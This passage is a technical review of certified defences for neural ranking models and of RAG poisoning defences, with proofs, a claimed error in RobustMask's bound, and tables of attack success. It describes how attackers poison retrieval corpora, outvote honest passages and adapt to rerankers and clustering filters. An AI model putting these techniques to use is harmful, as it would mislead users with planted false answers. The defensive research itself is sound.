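Developers can test adversarial training and detectors only on attacks somebody has already thought of, whereas a certificate also covers edits nobody has tried. Two defences, CertDR (2022) and RobustMask (December 2025), offer certificates for neural ranking models. CertDR could certify the top ten for fewer than one query in ten, and only against synonyms from a list the defender already has. RobustMask's reported rates are much higher, but its printed proof contains an error that makes the certificate far too easy to obtain.

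Both defences are limited because the document in eleventh place usually scores almost as high as the one in tenth, so a very small edit may be enough to swap them.

### What a certificate promises

The researchers who developed PRADA also defined the guarantee. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, call a model certified top-K robust on a ranked list if

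Rank(q, d′) > K for every document d below rank K and every d′ in S_d

Here S_d is the set of versions of d that the attacker is allowed to produce. With K = 10, the guarantee means that no allowed edit can lift a document from the second page of results to the first. It doesn't cover movement within the top ten, so the document in seventh place might still move to first.

Checking every version in S_d would take far too long. Randomised smoothing avoids this by making many random variations of each document, scoring each variation with the ordinary ranking model, and ranking the documents by their average scores. If an attacker changes only a few words, most of the random variations of the edited document could equally have come from the original, so the two documents' average scores can't be far apart. The proof only requires counting the variations that the attacker can affect, so it works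 for any neural network.

### CertDR and the synonym list

CertDR makes its variations by replacing each word w with a random choice from a set of similar words, T_w. If an attacker changes "keep" to "last", CertDR draws from the set for "last" instead. If the two sets share 90% of their words, nine draws in ten could have come from either.

For each word, let o_w be the smallest overlap between its set and the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker can replace E words, the document's average score can rise by at most

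o_d = 1 − (o_1 × o_2 × … × o_E)

where the product runs over the E words with the smallest overlaps. For three words with an overlap of 90%, the limit is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace every word in the document. If all 58 words of a passage had an overlap of 99%, the limit would be 0.44. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1 and add nothing.

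Write f̄ for the average score, and d_K for the document at rank K. The list is certified if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_K+1) > the largest o_d below rank K

This one comparison is enough, because no document below rank K starts with a higher score than the one at K + 1. The certificate also holds if attackers edit many documents at once, since the model scores each document separately.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 200 queries, each with 100 candidates, using 1,000 random variations per document. The table shows the share of queries with a certified list.

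| K | BERT, passages | BERT, long documents | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

For passages, BERT's 9.5% at K = 10 is 19 queries. BERT had twice as many certified lists at K = 5 as at K = 4. This can happen because the certificate depends on the gap at a single point in the list, and a list can have a wide gap between fifth and sixth place but almost none between fourth and fifth.

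CertDR builds its sets from the attacker's own synonym list. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different thesaurus, asks a language model for replacements or misspells a word. Liu and colleagues, who developed RobustMask, consider this the method's main weakness, because real attackers don't share their word lists.

The averaging also makes ordinary search worse. On long documents, it cut BERT's MRR@10 from 0.443 to 0.226. After Wu and colleagues trained the model on randomly altered text, the score rose to 0.364. In Liu and colleagues' later comparison on MS MARCO passages, CertDR lowered MRR@10 from 34.3 to 31.9.

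Wu and colleagues also ran PRADA against CertDR. The attack raised the rank of 57.4% of its target passages, compared with 91.4% for an undefended model and 64.6% for one trained on random synonym swaps. The comparison favours CertDR, because its rate covers only lists it had certified at K = 5, while the other two cover every query. The 57.4% doesn't contradict the certificate, because it counts any rise, not only one into the top five. At K = 10, CertDR certified only six of the 200 lists of long documents, so the attack's 40.0% success rate on those documents rests on very little data.

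### Hiding words at random

RobustMask, which doesn't need a synonym list, replaces randomly chosen words with the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its original training, leaving k of the document's T words visible. It scores many copies masked this way and averages the scores.

There are C(T, k) ways to choose k words out of T. Each choice is equally likely, so the smoothed score g(x) of a document x is the average score of its C(T, k) masked copies.

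Now suppose an attacker replaces R words, which turns x into x′. Some masks hide all R of them. Under those masks the two documents look identical and get the same score, so these copies add nothing to the difference between g(x′) and g(x). There are C(T − R, k) such masks, because all k visible words must come from the T − R words that the attacker left alone. The share of masks that leave at least one changed word visible is therefore

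Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

Any rise in the average has to come from this share. Let β be the average score of the edited document over those masks. The original document's scores can't be lower than zero, so

g(x′) − g(x) ≤ βΔ

and β can't be higher than 1.

The table gives Δ for a 58-word passage.

| Words hidden | Words left visible | 1 word changed | 3 words changed | 17 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
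| 30% | 41 | 0.707 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.397 | 0.788 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.103 | 0.284 | 0.889 |

If 41 words stay visible, almost every copy shows at least one of the three changed words, so the limit is nearly useless. Hiding 90% of the words lowers the limit to 0.284, but the model then has to score each copy from six words.

The method comes from image recognition. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid most of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits and proved that no class's share of the votes could change by more than Δ. With 45 of the 784 pixels visible, the classifier got 96.7% of the digits right, and at least half the pictures had a certificate against any change to eight pixels. With 100 visible, accuracy rose to 98.75%, but the typical certificate covered only four pixels. With five visible,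 the classifier was right less than a third of the time.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted the proof to text in a method called RanMASK. When they hid 90% of the words in short news items, they could certify the topic of more than half of them against any change to five words. For short texts with a positive or negative sentiment, the guarantee covered changes to two words, and accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. They could not train the model with 90% of the words hidden in these texts, because a single word such as "love" may carry all the sentiment.

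### Why a ranking is harder to certify than a label

If a classifier recognises a sports story in 98% of its masked copies, an attacker would have to lower that share to 50% before the label could change. A Δ of up to 0.48 therefore does no harm.

A search engine has to separate neighbouring passages on a list. Suppose the tenth passage has an average score of 0.61 and the eleventh 0.58, a gap of 0.03. With 90% of the words hidden, changing a single word could raise the eleventh passage's score by up to 0.103, so the order can't be certified against even a one-word change. An attacker may not be able to find such a word, but the proof can't rule it out.

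This is a problem for any long list. Scores run from 0 to 1, so all the gaps between neighbours add up to at most 1. With β at its safe value of 1, a certificate against three changed words needs a gap of at least 0.284. At most three of the 999 gaps in a list of 1,000 can be that wide, and at most one can be wide enough when 60% of the words are hidden.

The same arithmetic limits CertDR even without an attacker. Its 1,000 random variations leave a sampling error of 0.086, which the gap must also exceed. At most 11 places in a list can meet that condition, even if no word has a synonym. Halving the error would take about four times as many variations.

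A large gap is most likely near the top, when one passage clearly answers the question and the others don't. That fits the fall in CertDR's rates from K = 5 onwards. Defenders could set K for each query where the gap is widest, but to protect the whole first page they would have to set K to the number of results on it.

Hiding more words lowers Δ, but it may also shrink the gap, because it removes much of the text that distinguished the two documents. Liu and colleagues found that the share of certified MS MARCO queries fell as they hid more words, although the average number of changes a certificate covered rose.

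### An extra factor in the printed proof

The limit printed in the *RobustMask* paper isn't βΔ. It is

g(x′) − g(x) < αβΔ, where α = 1 / C(T, k)

The factor α is the probability of picking any particular mask. But the average over masks already includes that probability, so the printed formula divides by the number of masks twice.

A two-word document shows the error. Suppose the model receives one of the two words at random, and each word scores 0. The attacker replaces one of them with a word that scores 1, so the average score rises from 0 to 0.5. In this example, α is 1/2, β is 1 and Δ is 1/2. The printed theorem limits the rise to less than 0.25, while the corrected limit, βΔ, is 0.5, which equals the actual rise.

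For longer texts, the extra factor reduces the limit to almost zero. There are about 40 million ways to choose which six of 58 words to keep, so α is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A list would pass if the tenth document scored a few hundred-millionths more than the eleventh, which is true of almost any list without an exact tie.

Since β and Δ can't exceed 1, the printed limit stays below α no matter how many words the attacker changes. A list that passes with a gap of that size would be "certified" even against an attacker who replaces all 58 words and so could copy the top result.

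Neither Levine and Feizi nor Zeng and colleagues include this factor in their proofs. The mistake affects more than the theorem, because RobustMask's printed algorithm also calculates α and uses it to decide whether a list passes. The algorithm also compares plain averages without allowing for sampling error, which would usually be far larger than a gap of a few hundred-millionths.

### Estimating the score of a document nobody has seen

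Removing α doesn't fully repair the certificate. The defender still needs a value for β, the average score of the attacked document, without knowing what the attacker will write.

RobustMask estimates β by picking random positions in the document and treating them as the ones an attacker has changed. It then averages the scores over only the masks that leave at least one of those positions visible. But it never puts different words in those positions, so the average is for the unedited document.

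This way of estimating β comes from RanMASK, where it makes more sense. Zeng and colleagues wanted to limit how far the score of the correct label could *fall*. The affected copies can't lose more than they scored to begin with, so β there describes the original text, which the defender has. An attack on a ranking makes a score *rise*. If the affected copies of the original document have an average score of b, the attacker can raise them to 1 at most, and the limit is

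g(x′) − g(x) ≤ (1 − b)Δ

For a passage where b is 0.05, with three words changed and six visible, RobustMask's estimate of β gives a limit of 0.05 × 0.284, or about 0.014. The correct limit is 0.95 × 0.284, or about 0.27. The estimate is furthest off for documents with low scores, which most need an attack to reach the first page.

The correct formula does help defenders when documents score close to 1. Such documents have little room to rise, so a narrow gap between scores can be enough to guarantee the ranking near the top of a list of excellent answers.

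Liu and colleagues checked their estimate on 100 examples from MS MARCO, each consisting of a query and two passages. For each example, they drew 500 sets of positions and 1,000 masks per set, then compared β with the plain average over all masks. Once the number of words assumed to be changed was large enough, the two agreed almost perfectly, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) below 0.00001. They concluded that the average could replace β.

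The agreement is expected because, when many positions count as changed, almost every mask leaves at least one of them visible. The two averages therefore cover nearly the same copies of the same unedited text. The check can't show what happens when an attacker puts a well-chosen word into one of those positions.

Assuming random positions is also a weakness for classifiers, because a real attacker targets the words the model relies on most. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless replaced β with the plain average in their experiments, and *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence for text classifiers, does the same. Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by using Δ alone.

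### What remains of the reported rates

Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certified the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. The two rates wouldn't be comparable even if both proofs were sound. CertDR allows the attacker to change every word, but only to a listed synonym, while RobustMask allows any replacement for a limited number of words.

If the experiments had followed the printed rule exactly, nearly every list should have passed. Only 58% did, which suggests that the code departed from the rule, possibly by leaving out α. Even then, the certificates would depend on the faulty estimate of β. The test would have to be rerun with a valid limit to find out how many of the 58% would still pass.

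The other headline result is that RobustMask certified more than 20% of top-ten candidates against any change to as much as 30% of their text. In a 58-word passage, that is 17 words. With 90% of the words hidden, Δ is 0.889. If the eleventh passage had an average score of 0.5 and its affected copies did too, the tenth would need at least

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.889 ≈ 0.94

With 60% or fewer of the words hidden, it would need a score of almost exactly 1. Some lists may have a drop like that after the first result, but probably few have one after the tenth.

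### Masking as an ordinary defence

The errors in the proof don't affect how RobustMask performs against real attacks, which Liu and colleagues measured separately. The table compares masked versions of BERT and BGE with the undefended models, again by the share of attacks that reached the top ten on the 2019 TREC queries.

| Model | Pasted query | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
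| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| BERT, 30% hidden | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| BERT, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| BERT, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| BGE, no defence | 97.6% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| BGE, 60% hidden | 14.3% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| BGE, 90% hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 90% of the words hidden, BERT resisted all four attacks better than either of the adversarially trained models in the same test. Hiding words also helped against both inserted phrases and swapped words, which adversarial training rarely does. A short phrase or a few synonyms probably have little effect because most copies of the text hide most of them.

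Moderate masking only slightly reduced ranking quality in ordinary search. MRR@10 on MS MARCO fell from 34.3 to 34.0 with 30% of the words masked and to 34.1 with 60%, a much smaller loss than CertDR's. Training the model on masked text probably explains much of this.

These results call for caution, though, and not only because few documents were attacked. The protection was weaker further down the list. PAT put 24.4% of its documents into the top 20 both with no defence and with 90% of the words hidden from BERT. Liu and colleagues measured clean effectiveness for masked BERT but not for masked BGE. This makes BGE's zeros less convincing, since a model that hardly reacts to a document's text is also hard to manipulate.

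In their introduction, Liu and colleagues also write that RobustMask reduced PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The 57.4% is CertDR's figure for passages that rose at all on certified lists. RobustMask's tests used different queries and counted entries into the top 10 or top 20, and no result in its tables is 16.7%.

Random masking can look like a stronger defence than it is because it disrupts the attack's search. Many attacks try one edit at a time and keep those that help. If the model hides different words each time, the attack may keep useless edits and discard good ones. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a classifier using random masking tended to resist attacks best with a single masked copy of the text, and became more vulnerable as the number of copies rose and its answers became steadier. This suggests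 that much of its robustness came from the noise.

Zeng and colleagues also found that, under one synonym attack on news items, their masked classifier kept 55.1% accuracy when the masked copies voted on a label, but 42.7% when it averaged their raw outputs. A vote often stays the same after a small edit, so the attacker gets less feedback. RobustMask averages scores over many copies, which should reduce both effects. Measuring its robustness properly would still require an attacker who knows about the masking and optimises the document against the average.

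### Edits that no ranking certificate covers

Both certificates compare the original and the edited document position by position. Adding one word to "Cooked rice keeps for days" to make "Plain cooked rice keeps for days" therefore counts as changing every word, because each of the old words moves one place to the right. The new text is also one word longer, and the proofs assume that the length stays the same.

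Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word is therefore enough to void a certificate of this kind. The problem affects RobustMask's own tests. Liu and colleagues put the inserted phrases at the start of each document and cut the same amount of text from the end, to turn the insertion into a "word replacement". The length stays the same but nearly every word moves, so a certificate against three or even 17 changed words wouldn't cover these attacks, although the defence often stopped them in practice.

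IDEM and CRAFT, the strongest attacks on ranking models, insert whole sentences, so they too are outside both certificates.

Text classifiers have certificates that do cover insertions. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method, which deletes words at random instead of masking them. If an attacker inserts r words and the defender deletes each word with probability p, all the inserted words disappear with probability pʳ. The remaining text could then have come from the original.

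CERT-ED extended this to text classifiers with more than two labels. Deleting 90% of the words limits the certificate to six edits, even for a perfectly confident classifier, because 0.9⁶ is just over one half and 0.9⁷ is just under. In tests, CERT-ED certified the typical text against six edits for spam and unreliable news, but only two for film reviews.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) improved on this by deleting more words from longer texts. The average number of edits covered rose by more than 50%. They also report that the number of texts within a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

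Nobody seems to have built a ranking certificate on random deletion. Suppose an attacker inserts a sentence of 15 words, and the defender randomly deletes 90% of the words in each copy of the document. All 15 inserted words disappear from about 21% (0.9¹⁵) of the copies. The other 79% keep at least one of them, so a document with a score close to zero could in theory rise to 0.79. A certificate would therefore again need a very large gap between the scores of neighbouring documents.

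A certificate that covered whole sentences might not be desirable. If the food blogger replaced ten less useful words with her sentence about cooked rice, a certificate against any change to 17 words would still keep her page out of the top ten. CertDR mostly avoids this problem because synonyms are supposed to leave a page's relevance unchanged, but that is also why it needs a word list. The underlying difficulty, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel*, is that counting edits is only a stand-in for measuring changes in meaning.

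The certificates from CertDR and RobustMask don't cover new documents. They start from a ranked list and limit how far the documents on it can rise after an edit, but a passage added by corpus poisoning has no earlier version to compare it with. Certificates for RAG systems can cover added passages by assuming a limit on the number of poisoned passages instead of the number of changed words.

Both defences also assume that the candidate list is fixed. A page that BM25 ranks 1,200th isn't on the list, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. If its owner adds a few query words, BM25 may move it onto the list. The ranking model then scores it and could place it in the top ten, even if the list had a valid certificate before the edit.

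## Do defences built for retrieval-augmented generation close the gap?

A ranking defence has failed once an adversarial document reaches the top of the list. A RAG system can tolerate that, because its user sees an answer instead of a list. If a language model reads ten passages and one of them is false, the answer can still be right. Many RAG defences are therefore designed to stop poisoned passages from changing the answer, even when some are retrieved.

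These defences narrow the gap but do not close it. They work well when correct passages outnumber poisoned ones, or when the poisoned ones are easy to detect. Attacks published in 2026 often made both conditions fail with five or fewer poisoned passages. Some defences still stop most of the new attacks, but they usually make the system several times slower and sometimes reduce the number of correct answers.

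The usual test uses PoisonedRAG to add five passages per question, all supporting the same false answer, to a collection of millions. The retriever passes the five best matches to the language model. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack succeeded on about 90% of questions against an undefended system. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the false answer and not the correct one.

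### A vote among passages

RobustRAG, introduced in 2024, has the language model answer the question from each passage separately. It then combines the answers, for instance by keeping the keywords that several of them share. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer based on it but can't affect how the model reads the other passages.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for a question about how long cooked rice keeps. Five say a few days, three poisoned ones say a month, and two are off topic, so the correct answer wins by five votes to three. If the attacker publishes two more poisoned passages and they replace the off-topic ones in the results, the vote is tied at five each. If they replace two correct ones instead, the false answer wins by five to three.

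The worst case is easy to work out for a simple majority vote. Let c be the number of retrieved passages that support the correct answer before the attack, and p the number of poisoned passages that get in, each replacing a correct one. The correct answer keeps c − p votes, so it wins if

c − p > p, or p < c / 2

When seven of the ten passages are correct, the vote still gives the correct answer with three poisoned passages but not with four. When only one or two are correct, a single poisoned passage is enough to tie or win the vote.

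RobustRAG's certificate follows the same logic. It guarantees a correct answer whatever the poisoned passages contain, as long as their number stays within a stated limit. Its reported certified accuracy, the share of questions with this guarantee, was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions and 31–38% on open ones. Votes are easier to count when there are only a few possible answers, which may explain some of the difference.

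Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that the guarantee requires the retriever to return many passages that each answer the question on their own. No single passage can show which of two film directors was born first, for example, if each birth date is on a different page. The system also has to run the language model once per passage, which they think takes too much computation for most real systems.

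ReliabilityRAG finds passages that contradict each other and keeps a consistent set, giving more weight to reliable passages. In the rice example, the five correct passages agree with each other and contradict the three poisoned ones, so it would normally keep the correct ones. If there were five poisoned passages that agreed and only three correct ones, it would normally keep the poisoned ones. Its guarantee also holds only if the number of corrupted passages stays within a limit.

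### When a few pages are enough for a majority

Both guarantees assume that the attacker controls only a small minority of the retrieved passages. That is reasonable when hundreds of independent pages answer the question. But there may be only one honest page about a small company's refund policy, and an attacker who publishes two can outvote it.

An attacker needs a majority only of the five or ten passages that reach the language model, not of the whole collection. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about defences that combine several answers, noting that an attacker who injects enough texts can dominate what the model reads. Adding a few more pages to the open web takes almost no effort, but adding even one document to a company's internal collection may be much harder if the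 company controls who can upload.

A larger collection helps somewhat, because more unpoisoned passages compete to be retrieved. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) added one poisoned document per question to collections of different sizes. The share of questions on which the answer endorsed the false claim fell only from 59.8% with 100,000 passages to 41.5% with 21 million, although the collection was 210 times as large.

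### Removing passages that look alike

TrustRAG doesn't need most of the retrieved passages to be genuine. It groups them by their vectors and removes those that are suspiciously close together, because an attacker who writes five passages to support one false answer tends to repeat wording and arguments. It also has the language model assess the evidence. RAGDefender likewise groups the passages and compares them in pairs.

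Honest pages can look alike too, especially when they report the same fact. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with TRACE, a detector that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across the retrieved documents. TRACE gave false alarms on 13% of ordinary honest lists, but on 39% of lists in which at least three honest passages directly supported the correct answer. There were only 17 such lists, each tested with three language models, so the 39% is rough. It still suggests that this kind of detector is most likely to give false alarms where the evidence for the correct answer is strongest.

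FilterRAG, a filter by Edemacu and colleagues, looks for passages packed with words from the question and its likely answer. PoisonedRAG's passages fit that description, but so does a good FAQ page that repeats a question and answers it in one sentence.

### Eight defences against more varied passages

The attack in *Divide and Doubt* also adds five passages per question, but they support the false answer in different styles, and one casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The study used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and three language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

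It also tested four other defences. SeCon-RAG filters passages by clusters and conflicts, much like TrustRAG. RAGuard removes passages with unnatural text or an unusually close match to the question. InstructRAG teaches the language model to reason about which passages are useful, and Astute RAG has the model weigh them against its own knowledge.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three models, for attackers without access to the retriever. "Old" is PoisonedRAG and "new" is the attack from *Divide and Doubt*.

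| Defence | HotpotQA, old | HotpotQA, new | Natural Questions, old | Natural Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| RAGuard | 5.7% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 81.0% |
| Astute RAG | 48.0% | 63.0% | 32.3% | 37.7% |
| RobustRAG | 68.3% | 69.7% | 49.7% | 44.7% |
| InstructRAG | 79.0% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 83.7% |
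| RAGDefender | 92.0% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |

ReliabilityRAG was no better than having no defence, and RobustRAG did poorly even against the old attack. These results don't contradict the defences' guarantees, which depend on an honest majority among the retrieved passages. The test left no such majority because the attacker added five passages and the retriever returned only five. In a separate run of the new attack, poisoned passages made up 98.4% of those retrieved on HotpotQA and about 73% on Natural Questions, which may be why RobustRAG did better on Natural Questions. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) criticises tests like this because they measure whether a language model follows the attacker's text, not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence.

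The results for TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG are more informative because the new attack targets the similarity that both defences rely on. Both had almost completely stopped PoisonedRAG, but the new attack succeeded on 18% to 29% of questions. When the attacker could also use the retriever's gradients, the success rate on HotpotQA rose to 36% against TrustRAG and 38% against SeCon-RAG.

They were still the best defences in the test by a wide margin. However, the study doesn't report how often the defended systems answered correctly, and a system that throws out all five passages and replies "I don't know" also has an attack success rate of zero.

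Changing the retriever helped more than some of the defences did. Contriever is unusually easy to poison, and replacing it with DPR in an undefended system lowered the new attack's average success rate across both question sets from 85.5% to 61.8%. With DPR, fewer than half of the poisoned passages reached the top five.

### Testing how fragile a score is

Some defences try to keep poisoned passages from reaching the language model. They assume that a passage with a manipulated score gets that score from a few words, and should lose it when those words are removed.

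RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, computes a vector for each fragment, and averages the vectors in groups. Five fragments averaged in groups of three give each document ten vectors instead of one. The system searches once with each set of vectors and returns the documents that appear most often across these searches.

Suppose an attacker has tampered with two of the five fragments. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging drowns out one bad fragment in a group but not two. The number of groups containing both is

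C(5, 3) − C(3, 3) − 2 × C(3, 2) = 10 − 1 − 6 = 3

Here C(5, 3) is the number of groups, C(3, 3) the number with no bad fragment, and 2 × C(3, 2) the number with exactly one. Only three of the ten groups favour the attacker, so the document loses the vote. If the system joined the fragments' text before computing the vectors, nine of the ten groups would contain some of the attacker's text.

With three bad fragments, seven groups favour the attacker and the guarantee fails. RAGPart therefore still requires malicious content to be a minority, now within each document. An attacker who writes the whole document controls all five fragments. The guarantee also weakens as the attacker tampers with more documents. With n tampered documents, the number of groups per document that favour the attacker must stay below 10 / (n + 1). For three documents the limit is 2.5, so two bad fragments in each are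 too many, because they produce three such groups.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides one short stretch of each document at a time. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the shortened documents again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both methods consistently reduced attack success across four retrievers, with little loss in the retrievers' ability to find relevant documents. But they tested the methods on irrelevant documents that an attacker had altered to match a question. They acknowledge that neither method can stop a relevant document that makes a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, because retrievers measure relevance rather than truth.

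Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, also test fragility, but with gradients. Their method randomly hides words or switches off parts of the retriever, 20 times in the main experiments. Each time, it calculates how the passage's score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's parameters. If g is the resulting gradient, the passage's consistency is

‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²)

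If every run gives the same gradient, the consistency is 1. If half the runs give one gradient and the other half give another of equal length at right angles to it, the consistency falls to about 0.71. ProGRank lowers the passage's score by the negative logarithm of this number, about 0.35 in the second case, and adds a second penalty for runs that are far from the average. Both penalties apply mainly to passages near the top of the ranking.

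Under three attacks, ProGRank reduced the success rate to zero on all three sets of questions, as judged by a language model. Without a defence, the averages ranged from 76% to 91%. Yin and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade ProGRank, which succeeded on only 1.6% to 3.4% of questions on average. These are the best results for any defence described here, but the tests used pools of 50 honest passages per question instead of whole collections. All three attacks also used gradients to optimise strings of text, which should make a passage's score fragile, whereas a fluent passage that gives the wrong answer may have a stable score.

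Blocking every attack didn't always produce the most correct answers. On Natural Questions, the system answered 38.2% of questions correctly under attack with ProGRank, compared with 56.7% with GRADA, a graph-based reranker that let 5.5% of attacks succeed. When nobody was attacking, ProGRank reduced the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones on HotpotQA from 0.44 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes on the other two datasets were smaller, and one was a rise and the other a fall. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 for GRADA and almost two minutes for the slowest defence in the comparison.

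### A reranker as a defence

Many RAG systems already have a reranker, a neural ranking model that sorts the retriever's candidates before they are passed to the language model. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that a reranker blocks many older attacks. They trained one on honest documents only and used it to choose five passages from 100 candidates. They also appended the question to every candidate, so repeating it gave poisoned passages no advantage.

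With the reranker, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and the average number of poisoned passages among the final five fell from 4.6 to 1.2. On average, most of the final passages were therefore clean, which is the condition for a majority vote to work. The reranker also improved answers when there was no attack.

Yang and colleagues then wrote passages to suit the reranker. Their attack succeeded on 63.0% of questions without access to the reranker. When they had access, changing about 1% of the text raised the rate to 72.2%, and their passages filled an average of 4.2 of the five places. With only one poisoned passage, the attack still succeeded on 58.6% of questions.

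They also added RobustRAG or TrustRAG to the system with the reranker. The table compares PoisonedRAG with the stronger form of the new attack. An attack counts as successful here if the false answer appears in the first sentence of the response.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeds | Correct under PoisonedRAG | New attack succeeds | Correct under new attack | Minutes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
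| Reranker only | 34.8% | 28.6% | 72.2% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Reranker and RobustRAG | 28.8% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 15.6% | 25.3 |
| Reranker and TrustRAG | 21.8% | 41.4% | 48.0% | 26.0% | 16.8 |

With the reranker and no attack, the system answered 37.4% of questions correctly. TrustRAG did slightly better even under PoisonedRAG, possibly because the language model could also use its own knowledge. Under the new attack, TrustRAG gave more false answers than correct ones and took five times as long as the reranker alone. RobustRAG took more than seven times as long and barely helped, as expected when four of the five passages are poisoned.

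### One poisoned passage among ten

Korn tested conditions more favourable to the unpoisoned passages, adding one poisoned document per question and having the retriever return ten passages. He used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the original top ten passages contained the correct evidence. Each poisoned document described sources with the correct answer as outdated.

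He compared four ways of building a RAG system, all using the language model GPT-5-mini. The ordinary system reads all ten passages at once. The agent decides what to search for and when to stop. The debate system gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then argue. The recursive system writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages from related Wikipedia articles.

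The last column covers only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack.

| System | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% |

One malicious passage in ten misled the ordinary system on more than four out of five questions. Korn's selection guaranteed the right evidence in only one of the nine honest passages, so the other eight may not have supported the correct answer. The attacker's wording also mattered. A plainly written false passage, when the retriever returned it, misled the ordinary system on 49.3% of questions and the agent on only 14.9%.

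The debate system resisted attacks but gave fewer correct answers. Even without an attack, it hedged or gave no answer on 41.4% of questions. Korn warns that his version differs from the original design and may perform worse.

The agent and the recursive system kept their accuracy, which makes them more attractive than most of the dedicated defences. The agent was slower, taking a median of 11.0 seconds per question compared with 6.4 for the ordinary system. The recursive system resisted the attack best, but Korn can't tell whether it reasoned better or simply had far more genuine text to weigh against one false document. He also did not design the attack to exploit any of the new systems, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

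### Combining defences

Qian also used one poisoned document per question and tested several defences separately and together. The table shows how often the answer endorsed the false claim when the system was tested on Natural Questions with a collection of 361,000 passages. "Hybrid search" combines a dense retriever with BM25.

| Defence | Attack success | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | normal |
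| Hybrid search | 52.3% | not given |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 0.12 seconds longer |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds longer |
| Vote among 5 passages | 38.2% | 5 times as long |
| Vote among 10 passages | 31.4% | 10 times as long |
| All three, 5 passages | 25.6% | 6 times as long |
| All three, 10 passages | 21.3% | 11 times as long |

The combination worked better than any single defence. Hybrid search and the reranker keep some poisoned documents away from the language model, and the vote limits the damage from those that remain. One poisoned passage could win so many votes against four or nine clean ones probably because the clean passages often contain no clear answer, or give different ones.

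The true success rates may be lower than these. Qian used GPT-4 to judge the answers, and it counted 21.3% of attacks as successful even when the added document contained no false answer. The strongest combination had the same rate, so some of the remaining successes may not be real. The table doesn't show how often the answers were correct.

An attacker who optimised the documents against the reranker raised the success rate from 46.8% to 51.2%. When hybrid search was added, the rate rose from 41.5% to 44.1%, so the extra layer made adapting harder. Qian didn't test an attacker who adapts to the vote. The obvious way to adapt is to publish more documents, but the experiment allowed only one per question.

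## Do the tests reflect real search?

Published tests make both defences and attacks look stronger than they would be in real search. Researchers test most defences against attackers who don't know about them. They test most attacks on a collection that never changes, with a ranking model that uses only text and accepts unlimited queries. We can't assume these errors cancel out, because their sizes are unknown and probably differ from one system to another.

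### Attackers who know the defence

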